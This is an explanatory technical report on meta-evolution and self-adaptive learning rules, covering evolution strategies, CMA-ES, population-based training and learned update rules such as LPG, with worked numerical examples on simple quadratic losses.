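# Meta-evolution and self-adaptive learning rules: searching for the algorithm that trains agents

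## The two loops: learning, and choosing how to learn

Meta-evolution is a family of machine-learning methods that search for a good learning algorithm. A program that learns to play a game or steer a simulated robot usually improves by a procedure that people designed, including how large each correction should be, which quantity to increase, and how to use new experience. Meta-evolution adds a second, slower search around this training, which varies the procedure, trains agents with each variant, and keeps the variants whose agents perform best. It overlaps heavily with work called meta-learning, learning to learn and meta-optimisation, and researchers draw the boundaries differently.

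### Agents, rewards and two ways to improve

An agent is a program that acts in an environment. At each time step it receives a description of the current state, chooses an action, and gets back a number, the reward. Its policy assigns a probability to every action in every state. In most current work a neural network computes the policy, and a long list of numbers, the parameters θ, determines how the network behaves. An episode runs from a starting state to an end state or a time limit, and its return is the sum

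G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning means changing θ so that the expected return rises.

The usual tool is the gradient step. The gradient of a quantity with respect to θ lists how fast the quantity changes as each parameter increases slightly, and a gradient step moves all the parameters a short way in the direction that improves the quantity. The step size, or learning rate, sets how far they move. It is the standard example of a hyperparameter, a setting that training uses but does not change. An agent cannot differentiate its environment, so policy-gradient methods estimate the direction from experience, making actions that led to high returns more probable and other actions less probable. Many methods also train a value function, which estimates the return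 still to come from a given state.

Evolutionary search needs only a score (the "fitness") for each candidate, not a gradient. It keeps a population of candidates. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists three operations on this population: mutation randomly changes a member, crossover mixes two members, and selection picks the members that pass to the next generation. When the candidates are programs, stored as trees of operations, a mutation may replace a constant or a function at one node, and crossover exchanges nodes between two trees. Evolution strategies are a smoother variant for candidates that are lists of numbers. They make many copies of the current candidate, add random noise ε, scaled by σ, to each copy, compute each copy's score F, and move the candidate along the average of εF/σ, which estimates a gradient from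 the scores alone.

### One problem inside another

Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, define a reinforcement-learning algorithm as a function that takes the data an agent has gathered and returns the parameters of a policy. Let that function depend on meta-parameters η, which may be a single number, the weights of a second neural network, or the text of a program. Training then repeats

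θₖ₊₁ = U(θₖ, Dₖ; η)

where Dₖ is the experience that the agent gathered with parameters θₖ and U is the learning rule. This is the inner loop. One complete run of it, from the starting parameters θ₀ to the final θₙ, is an agent lifetime. The outer loop looks for the η whose lifetimes end well. In the form that Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, gave it, the outer loop maximises

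J(η) = E[ G(θₙ) ]

where G(θₙ) stands for the expected return of the finished agent, and the average E runs over environments and over starting parameters θ₀. Both averages are there for a reason. A rule with a single starting point behind its score may owe that score to luck, and a rule with a single environment behind it may owe it to some quirk of that environment. No search can compute the averages exactly, so in practice it estimates them from a finite set of meta-training environments and a few random starts in each.

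The same nesting exists outside reinforcement learning. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an inner loop that fits a model to the examples of one task, and an outer loop that works across a set of tasks and measures its loss on test data the inner loop did not train on.

J(η) also depends on which part of a lifetime counts. Oh and colleagues count the return at the end. Beck and colleagues use a more general objective that starts counting at the Kth episode. With K = 0, early mistakes lower the score. With a larger K, the agent can take risks in the first episodes without lowering its score, so two outer searches over the same rules and environments may select different rules if they use different values of K.

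An outer loop can increase J by mutation and selection, by evolution strategies, or by a meta-gradient, the derivative of an agent's later performance with respect to η. Computing the meta-gradient means using the chain rule to trace the influence of η through the agent's successive updates, which requires every update to be differentiable and takes a lot of memory. In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used a meta-gradient to adjust a shared neural network that determined how a large population of agents learned, each in its own environment. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) argue for evolution instead, because their candidates are pieces of code. A small edit to code can change the whole course of training, and there is no gradient to follow from one program to the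 next.

### What the outer loop may change

In the narrowest case, the outer loop changes only hyperparameters, such as the step size, discount factor, or mutation rate. This search space has few dimensions, and nearly every point in it is a working algorithm.

A wider search changes the loss function, the quantity whose gradient the agent follows. Learned Policy Optimisation, one case in the comparison by Goldie and colleagues, starts from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard hand-designed algorithm. It replaces only the "drift function", the term that penalises large changes of policy, with a small neural network.

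The outer loop can go further and change the whole update rule. The 2020 rule of Oh and colleagues is a network that takes rewards and the agent's own outputs as input, and determines how to adjust the probabilities of actions and what the agent should learn to predict. The researchers did not tell it to predict future reward. Sygkounas and colleagues had a language model write complete training procedures, and banned several standard ingredients during the search to push it towards unfamiliar ones. Even so, the policy network, the optimiser and the training loop around the rule stayed fixed.

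The widest searches change the search procedure itself. In *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the inner loop uses a language model to write new solutions to a problem by modifying earlier ones. A search strategy decides which earlier solution to modify, what kind of change to request, and which other solutions to show the model as inspiration. When the best score has risen too little over a window of attempts, the outer loop has a language model write a new strategy, which continues from the existing population of solutions. Reusing the population saves a great deal of computing, but it means that a strategy's score is not an estimate of J(η). The score comes from one stretch of one run, and gains are easier to make early in a run than late. *EvoX* partly corrects for this by giving more weight to gains from a higher starting score, but this is not equivalent to testing each strategy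 in a fresh run.

### Neighbouring ideas

Ordinary training has only the inner loop, although a researcher who tries five step sizes and keeps the best is running an outer loop by hand. Architecture search also has two loops, but its outer loop changes the network's layers and connections while keeping the way it learns fixed. Sygkounas and colleagues instead searched over learning rules and gave every candidate the same policy network, with two hidden layers of 256 units, so that a difference in score would come from the rule.

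Meta-evolution is harder to distinguish from fast adaptation. Much of meta-reinforcement learning aims at agents that learn a new task within a few episodes because it resembles tasks they have practised. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot cook that has trained in many kitchens and must find its way around a new one. Two well-known methods are MAML, which searches for starting parameters that need only a gradient step or two, and RL², which trains a network to learn new tasks through changes in its memory. Both fit the formula for J(η), but their results apply to a narrow family of tasks. Oh and colleagues object that such methods also tie the result to a single agent architecture, because they do not clearly separate the agent from the algorithm. Meta-evolution in the sense used here differs in degree. It is closer to what Beck and colleagues call the many-shot setting, where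 the inner loop runs for hundreds of episodes or more and the goal is usually an algorithm that can train new agents on new problems.

### Where the idea and the name came from

Evolutionary computing had an outer loop by the 1970s. In *Adaptive Search Using a Reproductive Meta-Plan*, Mercer and Sampson (1978) worked with John Holland's "reproductive plans", now known as genetic algorithms. They used a second reproductive plan to control the parameters of the first, and the first plan improved more with the second than without it. They were responding to limitations in an earlier meta-plan by Cavicchio, which was not evolutionary.

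In his 1987 diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, Jürgen Schmidhuber went further. He argued that a system that learns how to learn should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it. Schmidhuber (2026) writes in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* that he applied the evolution of programs to itself, with a meta level, a meta-meta level and so on, and called the method "Meta Evolution". He reported in the thesis that his experiments with a self-referential language showed no concrete case of self-reference, and that the computers of the time were too weak to make one likely.

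Schmidhuber still uses a strict definition, in which true meta-learning requires code that can rewrite itself and is much more than adjusting hyperparameters such as mutation rates. Most of the literature is looser, and *Agentic Large Language Models* defines the outer loop as the one that optimises hyperparameters. The old name "meta-evolution" has come back for systems built on language models. Liu and colleagues use it for EvoX, and *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) contains a "Meta-Evolution Loop" that improves the method for improving a harness (the prompts, tools and control code around a model).

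### A worked example with one number

Take a learner with a single parameter x, whose task is to minimise f(x) = ax²/2. The positive number a sets how steep the valley is, and the minimum lies at x = 0. The slope at x is ax, so gradient descent with step size η gives

x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηa. The learner converges when this factor is between −1 and 1, so η must be between 0 and 2/a. In the terms used above, x is the agent's parameter θ, the step size is the meta-parameter η, and each value of a is an environment.

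Suppose the outer loop scores step sizes on a = 1 only. It picks η = 1, which makes the factor zero and solves the task in one step from any starting point, the best any rule could do. The same step size gives a factor of −3 on a = 4. From x = 1 the learner moves to −3, then 9, then −27, and its loss grows ninefold at every step.

If the outer loop now scores each step size by its worse result on a = 1 and a = 4, it must minimize the larger of |1 − η| and |1 − 4η|. The minimum is where the two are equal, at η = 0.4. The factors are then 0.6 and −0.6, and ten steps bring x below 1% of its starting value on both tasks. The learner no longer solves a = 1 in one step, but it now converges on a = 4 as well. With η = 0.4 it converges only for a below 5, and on a = 10 the factor is −3 again. If a = 10 joins the set, the worst-case choice falls to η = 2/11, about 0.18, and the slowest tasks need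 23 steps to get below 1%.

The choice of η also depends on how it is scored. J(η), as defined earlier, is an average rather than a worst case. An outer loop that averaged the loss on a = 1 and a = 4 after a single step from x = 1 would choose η = 17/65, about 0.26. This almost solves the steep task but leaves x at 74% of its starting value on the shallow one.

So far the outer loop could change only a number. If it can also change the form of the rule, it can find one that divides the slope by the curvature, which for these tasks is a. That rule moves x to zero in one step for every a, including values not used in training, which no fixed step size can do. But it still depends on the family of tasks, because on a function that curves downward, dividing by the curvature moves the learner towards a maximum. So even when a learned rule has a perfect score, only testing it in a new environment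 can show whether it still works there.

### The price of a score

Computing a score on the parabola takes a few multiplications. For a real agent, it takes at least one lifetime and usually many, because the score is an average. The total compute is roughly the number of candidates times the number of environments times the number of random starts in each times the compute for one lifetime. When the inner loop is itself a search, as in *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build*, every outer step requires a full inner search on every task.

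In 2020, Oh and colleagues limited the compute needed for each lifetime by training on toy problems, mostly small grid worlds and chains of states. Each lifetime still took between 1 million and 30 million steps. They ran 960 lifetimes in parallel for about 10 billion steps in total, which took about 24 hours on 16 Google TPU cores. Other searches need a lot of compute because they test many candidates. Goldie and colleagues report that the evolutionary search that found Lion, an optimiser written as a short formula, evaluated 30,000 functions for a single random seed, even though it started from hand-made optimisers. That search used supervised learning, where candidates can be scored quickly, whereas reinforcement learning also has to simulate an environment.

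Language models reduce the number of candidates that need testing because they propose fewer useless ones. Goldie and colleagues put the number at tens of algorithms instead of thousands. Sygkounas and colleagues still needed more, with 24 candidates per subpopulation in each of 10 generations. Each candidate went through 25 full training runs (five environments with five seeds each), for a total of 6,000 runs per subpopulation. One generation took about 30 hours on four A100 graphics processors, so a complete search took about 300 hours. They name the computing time required as a main limitation.

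Beck and colleagues point out that such a search can be worthwhile if the learned algorithm is used often enough to make the resources spent finding it relatively small. If a rule halved the computation needed for every later training run, it would have to train 12,000 agents to save as much as the 6,000 runs used to find it, and the saving would have to hold on tasks outside the five used to score it.

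## Settings that are inherited and mutated with the solution

Self-adaptation avoids most of the computation a separate outer loop would need by adjusting a search's settings while it runs. Each candidate carries a solution and its own copy of a setting, such as the typical size of a mutation. Offspring inherit mutated copies of both. Selection compares the solutions alone, so a setting spreads only if the candidates that carry it do well.

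### Feedback rules and outer runs

Feedback rules also change a setting during the run, and people often confuse them with self-adaptation. The program measures something, such as the share of recent mutations that succeeded, and a formula turns the measurement into a new setting for the whole population. *Self-Adaptation in Evolution Strategies* (Meyer-Nieberg, 2007) follows earlier taxonomies in distinguishing the two by whether the new value comes from a function the designer fixed or from the search's own mutation and selection. If selection became random, a self-adapted setting would drift with no consistent direction, because nothing else steers it.

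A separate outer run can also tune the settings. The meta-plan of Mercer and Sampson worked this way, and Meyer-Nieberg traces the idea to a suggestion by Weinberg in 1970. *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) describes a modern form, the nested evolution strategy. Several populations, each with its own settings, run for a number of generations without contact, and the outer selection then keeps the best populations. This evaluates a setting by the performance of a whole population, whereas self-adaptation evaluates it by a single candidate.

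Self-adaptation is about as old as these alternatives. In 1967, Reed, Toombs and Barricelli evolved strategies for a simplified poker game. Half of each player's genome held settings such as the mutation probability, which varied at random along with the playing strategy. Meyer-Nieberg reports that the simulation came close to the best plan in a game where that plan was known.

### Why the best step shrinks near the optimum

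The evolution strategies in the previous section descend from a simpler method that students in Berlin devised in the 1960s to improve physical objects, including a jointed plate in a stream of air. Their procedure had two rules: change all the variables slightly and at random, and keep the new version unless it is worse. With n variables, the new version is

x′ = x + σz

where z is a list of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution and σ is the step size, or mutation strength.

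A short calculation shows why no fixed σ works for long. Suppose the loss is the squared distance to the optimum, which researchers call the sphere function, and the current distance is R. One component of the mutation, σz₁, points towards the optimum. The others point sideways, and when n is large their squared lengths add up to about σ²n. The new squared distance is therefore about

R² − 2Rσz₁ + σ²n

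The mutation is an improvement only if z₁ is greater than σn/(2R). Almost half of all mutations succeed when σ is tiny, but each gains almost nothing, and when σ is large, successes are too rare to matter. Ingo Rechenberg, one of the Berlin students, named the range between these extremes the "evolution window". Both the chance of success and the relative gain depend on σ only through σn/R, so the best σ is a fixed multiple of R/n and halves when the distance R halves.

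Progress on the sphere is fastest when σn/R ≈ 1.23. With 100 variables, the best σ is about 0.12 at R = 10 and 0.012 at R = 1. If a search still used σ = 0.12 at R = 1, fewer than one mutation in a hundred million would succeed. Beyer and Schwefel show a milder case with ten variables and σ fixed at 1, where the search improves quickly for a while and then almost stops.

### The one-fifth success rule

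Successful mutations can be counted during a search even though R is unknown. Rechenberg calculated the success probability at which progress is fastest for two very different functions. It was about 0.27 on the sphere and 0.184 in a "corridor", a linear slope between walls. Neither value depended on the number of variables, so he proposed 0.2 as a compromise. If more than one mutation in five succeeds, the steps are too small and σ should rise, and if fewer succeed, σ should fall.

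In the version that Beyer and Schwefel give, the program keeps σ constant for a number of generations, counts the successes, and then divides or multiplies σ by a factor between 0.85 and 1. *Large Language Models for Tuning Evolution Strategies* (2024) uses a form that updates after every mutation:

σ ← σ exp[τ(s − 1/5)]

where s is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. With τ = 0.1, a success raises σ by about 8% and a failure lowers it by about 2%. One success and four failures cancel exactly, so σ settles where a fifth of mutations succeed. The compromise costs little on the sphere. By the approximation above, a success rate of 0.2 still gives about 93% of the greatest possible speed.

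This feedback rule works because Rechenberg had already worked out what success rate to aim for. Beyer and Schwefel note that it controls only one setting and suits a search with one parent and one offspring, because other designs have other ideal success rates. They add that it fails on functions where even very small mutations succeed less than a fifth of the time, because it keeps shrinking σ until the search stalls.

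### The log-normal rule

Rechenberg also tried a population in which each member carried its own step size. According to Meyer-Nieberg, it converged faster than a search with the one-fifth rule on both of his test functions, and it also worked where that rule was unsuitable. In 1974 Hans-Paul Schwefel gave the idea its standard form. Each offspring first gets a new step size, and the new step size then determines the mutation of the solution:

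σ′ = σ exp(τN(0,1))

x′ = x + σ′z

Here N(0,1) is one draw from a standard normal distribution, and τ controls how quickly step sizes change. The first line multiplies σ by a random factor because adding a random amount could make σ negative, which would be meaningless. Multiplication also suits the sphere, where σ must shrink by a constant factor in each generation for the search to keep closing a constant fraction of the distance to the optimum.

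Beyer and Schwefel suggest starting with τ = 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 variables. A draw one standard deviation above the average then multiplies σ by e^0.1, a rise of about 10%. Twenty such rises multiply it by e², or about 7.4, so a badly chosen step size can change a lot within a few dozen generations. Without selection, a change this large is very unlikely because rises and falls mostly cancel. After twenty generations, about two thirds of lineages are still within a factor of 1.6 of their initial step size.

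The log-normal rule for updating the mutation strength σ has a slight upward bias. In *Mutation Strength Adaptation of the (μ/μ_I, λ)-ES for Large Population Sizes*, Omeradzic and Beyer (2024) note that under random selection, σ is equally likely to rise or fall, but is multiplied by exp(τ²/2) on average. At τ = 0.1, this is an average increase of about 0.5% per generation. An alternative rule, σ′ = σ(1 + τN(0,1)), leaves the average unchanged.

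The program mutates σ before it mutates the solution, so a successful offspring passes on the step size that produced it. If the program mutated the solution first, with the old σ, and changed σ afterwards, an offspring might succeed with a step size of 0.12 and pass on 0.15.

The same method can handle many settings at once. A candidate may carry a separate step size for each variable. *Neutrality* points out that this doubles the number of values the search has to evolve. A candidate may even carry a full description of which variables should change together, which takes n(n + 1)/2 numbers for n variables, or 5,050 for 100 variables. Selection among a few hundred offspring gives very little information about each number.

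### Cumulative step-size adaptation and CMA-ES

Cumulative step-size adaptation goes back to feedback, but uses more information than a count of successes. It keeps a fading sum of the steps that the search has recently taken, known as the evolution path. If successive steps point in similar directions, the path grows long, and the search could have covered the same ground with fewer, larger steps. If they keep undoing one another, the path is short and the steps are too large. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016) compares the length of the path with the length it would have on average if selection were random. In the notation of Omeradzic and Beyer, the updates are

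s ← (1 − c)s + √(c(2 − c)μ) ⟨z⟩

σ ← σ exp[(‖s‖/E − 1)/D]

where s is the path, c sets how fast old steps fade, and ⟨z⟩ is the average of the random directions z behind the μ selected offspring. E is the expected length under random selection, roughly √n, and D damps the change. With 100 variables and D = 10, a path 10% longer than expected raises σ by 1%.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) combines this rule with a second one for the shape of the mutations. It draws candidates from a normal distribution centred on the current best estimate. The distribution's covariance matrix C records how strongly each pair of variables should vary together. After each generation, the program adjusts C to favour the directions of recent successful steps. In a long, narrow valley, the candidates therefore spread out along the valley. By 2007, Meyer-Nieberg considered CMA-ES the state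 of the art in evolutionary optimisation of real numbers.

Hansen and Ostermeier called CMA-ES "derandomised self-adaptation", which has added to the confusion over terms. As this report uses the terms, CMA-ES is a feedback rule, because all candidates in a generation share σ and C instead of carrying their own copies, and fixed formulas calculate both from the outcome of selection.

### The argument that good settings spread

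Self-adaptation has no formula for a good setting. Its supporters rely on an argument about inheritance, and several of that argument's premises can fail.

τ must be large enough that candidates differ in σ, so that selection can favor the better values, but small enough that offspring inherit a good σ nearly intact. Omeradzic and Beyer tested two values of τ on a sphere with 100 variables, using 100 parents and 200 offspring. With τ ≈ 0.07, the self-adapting search closed about 3.5% of the remaining distance per generation. Halving τ cut this to 1.1%. Two versions of cumulative step-size adaptation closed 2.3% and 0.7%, so the choice of constants mattered more than the choice between feedback and self-adaptation. Self-adaptation still requires someone to choose τ by hand.

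Better settings must also improve scores by enough to be detectable despite noise. Meyer-Nieberg studied a search with one parent and noisy scores. When the noise was large, selection became almost random and σ began to change at random. Larger steps still led to worse candidates somewhat more often, so σ also tended to shrink, although larger steps would have made real differences easier to detect. Averaging several parents protected the search from this. The premise also requires that settings that help now also help later, which selection after a single generation cannot test.

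Selection has to be strict enough that it doesn't favor tiny steps. Almost half of all tiny mutations succeed, so they are the safest choice for a parent that needs only one success from two offspring. Beyer and Schwefel conclude that if mutations at the best step size succeed one time in five, each parent should have at least five offspring. They also explain why Schwefel discarded all the parents in every generation, even when they were better than their offspring. If σ is far too large, nearly every offspring is worse than its parent, and keeping the parents yields little information about how to change σ. When the parents are discarded, selection keeps the offspring that lost the least fitness, and these tend to have smaller steps.

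Self-adaptation requires that a setting that worked in one generation still work in the next. The sphere function meets this condition easily. If the distance to the optimum shrinks by 3.5% per generation, so does the best step size σ, and with τ ≈ 0.07 a typical mutation changes σ by twice as much. On a function whose shape changes abruptly, inherited step sizes may be wrong for many generations.

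The last premise is that selection scores the same thing that survives. Many evolution strategies break it by averaging the μ best offspring to form the next parent. The sideways errors of these offspring partly cancel, by a factor of up to √μ, which makes larger steps worthwhile. But selection scores each offspring before the averaging, so the scores don't reflect this benefit. Meyer-Nieberg gives this as the reason such strategies are so sensitive to τ. A nested strategy can fix this by comparing populations after averaging. Beyer and Schwefel report that two inner populations were enough to find the best step size.

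### Population-based training

Population-based training (PBT) applies the same idea to neural networks. Candidates still inherit and mutate their settings, but gradient descent improves the solution, which here is the network's weights. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced it at DeepMind. In the form they used most for reinforcement learning, it works as follows:

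1. Start a population of networks with random weights and randomly chosen hyperparameters, and train them all in parallel.
2. After every 1 to 10 million steps in the environment, rank each network by its average return over its last ten episodes.
3. If a network is in the bottom 20%, overwrite its weights and hyperparameters with those of a random network from the top 20%.
4. Multiply each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and continue training from the copied weights.

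The outer loop thus acts within an agent's lifetime instead of between lifetimes. A population of 40 uses about as much computing as 40 ordinary training runs, but with enough machines it takes no longer than one. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes the process mathematically as continuous learning interrupted by genetic jumps.

PBT satisfies the premises of the inheritance argument less fully than the log-normal rule does. In an evolution strategy, the new σ produces the mutation that selection then evaluates, but in PBT, a network that has just copied a strong one starts with weights that its new hyperparameters did not produce. A harmful change can survive for some time because those weights already perform well, so the training between comparisons has to be long enough for the new settings to affect performance.

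### Why it produces a schedule

A network's final weights depend on the whole sequence of hyperparameters in its lineage. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of training, so PBT cannot search them all. Instead, it keeps the partial sequences that have worked so far and extends them with small changes.

A sequence of step sizes can outperform any fixed one. In the previous section, the goal was to find one step size η for two separate tasks with curvatures 1 and 4. Suppose both curvatures occur in one task, with the loss (x² + 4y²)/2. The best fixed step size is still 0.4, which shrinks both coordinates to 60% of their size at each step. But starting from (1, 1), gradient descent with η = 0.25 and then η = 1 moves to (0.75, 0) and then to (0, 0), the exact minimum. Used alone, a step size of 1 makes y diverge, and 0.25 removes only a quarter of x at each step.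 The reverse order also reaches the minimum, but its loss rises from 2.5 to 18 after the first step, so selection based on the loss at that point would discard it.

Jaderberg and colleagues observed such sequences. In machine translation, the learning rate of the surviving lineage began small, jumped by three orders of magnitude and then decayed roughly exponentially, much like the schedule that experts had worked out by hand. On one 3D level of DeepMind Lab, where the agent had to remember where in a maze it had found the goal, PBT gradually lengthened the stretch of experience from which the agent learned at each update. Agents trained from the start with PBT's final hyperparameters, held fixed, did worse than agents trained with full PBT.

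### The original results

| Task | Population | Without PBT | With PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels (% of human score) | 40 | 93 | 106 |
| Atari, 4 games (% of human score) | 80 | 147 | 181 |
| StarCraft II, 6 small tasks (% of human score) | 30 | 36 | 39 |
| English–German translation (BLEU, test set) | 32 | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation (Inception score) | 45 | 6.45 | 6.89 |

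The three reinforcement-learning rows compare PBT with a random search over hyperparameters that used the same number of networks and training steps, which makes them a fair test of what copying and perturbing add. The translation baseline was harder to beat because its schedule had come from extensive hand tuning and Bayesian optimisation. PBT raised BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, by 0.52 points on the data used to compare members but by only 0.35 on the test set. For image generation, the researchers selected networks by one version of the Inception score, an automatic rating of the images, and reported another to avoid tuning to the final measure.

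In ablations on DeepMind Lab, copying only the weights helped somewhat, but copying both weights and hyperparameters worked best. On Atari, populations of ten or fewer gave erratic and sometimes poor results, because the method is greedy and a small population soon loses its variety. Populations of 20 to 40 were enough for consistent gains.

### Successors, and PBT for language models

Several successors to PBT replaced the random factors of 0.8 and 1.2 with better-informed choices. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) cites population-based bandits (PB2), which chooses new settings using a statistical model of the population's results so far, and an extension of PB2 that handles settings that are categories rather than numbers. A later method, Bayesian generational PBT, also searches over network architectures. DexPBT (2023), which trained simulated robot hands and arms,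 let each member of the population make its own decisions without a central coordinator. PBT also helped train the agents that reached human level at Quake III Capture the Flag and grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019.

In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) found little earlier use of PBT with language models. Their system, PBPT, trains eight copies of a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Hyperparameters such as the number of answers sampled per task greatly affect how long a training step takes, so PBPT compares members after equal running time instead of equal steps. Scores on small validation sets are noisy, so a member copies another only if it is in the bottom quarter and far behind the leader. If the gap is moderate, it keeps its weights and PBPT mutates only its settings.

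Xu and colleagues compared each PBPT population with eight independent runs that used the same computing time. The population had the higher average on held-out tasks in all four benchmarks, which covered puzzles, mixed reasoning problems and two kinds of assistant work with software tools. Its advantage on the puzzles depended on the starting settings. With carefully tuned settings, the population averaged 77.6% accuracy and the independent runs 75.4%. But the models with the best validation scores reached 78.1% and 78.0%, so a developer who planned to train eight models and keep one would have gained almost nothing. With deliberately poor settings, the independent runs improved at first and then collapsed to an average of 40.9%, while the population reached 76.4%.

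About four fifths of that improvement came from copying weights rather than from better settings. In a version without mutation, all eight members kept the same poor settings and could only copy one another's weights, yet they averaged 70.1%. Some of the remaining six points may come from how the models answered at test time, because PBPT could also mutate the sampling temperature (the randomness of the answers), which the other versions kept fixed. Each figure comes from a single population whose members had copied one another, so the small differences between members are a poor guide to how much the results would vary if the experiment were repeated.

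### A better schedule or a luckier network

Population-based training (PBT) can succeed by finding a better way to train, or by spreading the weights of networks that happened to do well. Only the first produces a reusable learning algorithm. Jaderberg and colleagues observed the second in reinforcement learning, where an agent that was lucky in exploring its environment soon passed its weights to the rest of the population.

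One test is to train new networks from scratch with the settings that PBT found. Xu and colleagues combined the final settings of a population into one fixed configuration, mostly by taking medians. On a set of reasoning tasks, eight new runs with this configuration beat the original baseline but fell short of PBPT. Some of the gain therefore carries over to new networks, but a fixed configuration leaves out the schedule. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) replayed entire schedules. In image classification, a single new network trained with the discovered schedule did about as well as the population had. In reinforcement learning, the replayed schedules gave worse and less stable results, and the paper suggests that PBT may be better understood in that setting as a way of training weights than of finding hyperparameters.

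## Update rules learned by a neural network

Population-based training changes the settings of a learning rule but not the rule itself. A neural network can replace the rule. The network's input is a record of what an agent did, predicted and received, and its output determines how the agent's parameters change. The network's weights, often thousands of numbers, are the meta-parameters η.

### From a formula to a network

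The simplest policy-gradient algorithm waits until an episode ends and then, for each step t, moves the agent's parameters in the direction

Gₜ ∇θ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

where π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, and Gₜ is the return from step t onwards. The easiest way to compute Gₜ is to go through the episode backwards, because Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 0, 0 and 1, this gives 1 for the last step, then 0.9, then 0.81. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, could do the same calculation with a single number in its memory. It could also learn a different calculation that trains agents better.

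Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), the 2020 rule of Oh and colleagues, puts such a network in the place of Gₜ. The network is an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, and it processes each stretch of experience from the last step to the first. Its input at each step consists of the reward, a flag for the end of an episode, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action, and the agent's predictions y for the current and the next state. It outputs a number π̂ and a vector ŷ, and the agent's parameters move along the average of

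π̂ ∇θ log π(a|s) − α ∇θ KL(y(s) ‖ ŷ)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term makes the action more or less probable, depending on the sign of π̂. The second moves the agent's prediction towards the target ŷ.

The prediction y(s) is a list of 30 numbers that add up to 1. The researchers did not specify what the numbers should mean, and at the start of the outer loop they have no meaning. They become useful only if the network learns both to set targets that carry information about the future and to use that information when it computes π̂. The agents updated their parameters every 20 steps, while most training episodes lasted between 20 and 2,000 steps, so a reward often came in a later 20-step segment than the actions that caused it. To credit those actions, a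 rule needs to use predictions in place of rewards still to come, which is called bootstrapping. Standard algorithms use the value function for this.

LPG never receives the agent's observations or its list of actions. The same network can therefore train an agent that looks up its state in a table or one that takes screen images as input, however many actions the agent has. The restriction also makes it harder for the rule to memorise particular environments.

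Some learned rules output a loss instead of targets, and the agent follows the gradient of that loss. The two approaches are similar, because a target and a fixed measure of distance together define a loss.

### Differentiating through the agent's updates

To compute a meta-gradient, the outer loop applies the chain rule to the update θₖ₊₁ = U(θₖ, Dₖ; η):

dθₖ₊₁/dη = (∂U/∂θₖ)(dθₖ/dη) + ∂U/∂η

The first term carries forward the effect that η had through earlier updates, and the second adds its direct effect on the current one. If J is the performance after K updates, the meta-gradient is

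dJ/dη = (∂J/∂θ_K)(dθ_K/dη)

The parabola from the first section shows how this works. With a = 1, a starting point of x = 1, and two steps with η = 0.5, x goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. The derivative of x with respect to η starts at 0, since η doesn't affect the starting point, and is −1 after each of the two steps. The final loss is x²/2, so its derivative with respect to η is 0.25 × (−1) = −0.25. This is negative, so a slightly larger step size would lower the loss.

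Oh and colleagues replaced this loss with an agent's return, so they had to estimate the derivative from experience. They let the updated agent act, applied the policy-gradient formula a second time to find which changes to the updated parameters would raise the return, and traced those changes back through the updates to η.

Memory is the main obstacle. Most updates already contain a gradient, so a meta-gradient requires the gradient of a gradient. The usual method of differentiation starts from the final performance and works backwards, which requires the intermediate results of every update. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, give the memory for K updates as proportional to

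K(A + P)

where A is the size of the network activations within one update and P the size of the agent's parameters and optimiser state. A program can throw the activations away and recompute them when it needs them, which reduces the total to A + KP. It could also calculate dθ/dη forwards, alongside training, and store no history at all. But the computation then grows with the number of meta-parameters times the number of agent parameters, which is prohibitive when both belong to neural networks.

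Kemaev and colleagues reduced the A term by combining the forward and backward methods, so the program no longer has to store the activations of the inner gradient calculation. In tests with language models, this part of the memory fell by about 75% in four fifths of configurations and by more than 90% in the best ones. Each outer step also took up to 25% less time. The KP term remains, and the tests covered only two, four or eight updates at a time.

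An agent's lifetime contains too many updates to differentiate through all at once, so Oh and colleagues differentiated through a short window of updates and then moved the window along the lifetime. This biases the meta-gradient because it leaves out any effect of the update rule's parameters, η, that appears after the window ends.

### Comparing whole lifetimes

Evolution strategies estimate the gradient using only the scores of agents trained with slightly different values of η. In the parabola example, two steps with η = 0.6 end at a loss of 0.0128, and two steps with η = 0.4 end at 0.0648. Dividing the difference in loss by the 0.2 difference in η gives −0.26, close to the exact gradient of −0.25 at η = 0.5. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) used pairs like this one, with equal and opposite changes to η, to reduce noise in the estimate.

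A single pair of opposite perturbations is enough to show which way to change one meta-parameter. A network has thousands, and each perturbation changes all of them at once, so a pair shows only whether one random direction is better than its opposite. Randomness in the agents' starting parameters and exploration adds more noise, so the outer loop has to average over many lifetimes. In *Evolved Policy Gradients*, Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested 64 perturbed loss functions per outer step and trained four agents with each, which comes to 1.28 million lifetimes over 5,000 outer steps. For a simulated hopping robot, each lifetime lasted about 8,000 time steps, so the full run took more than 10 billion time steps.

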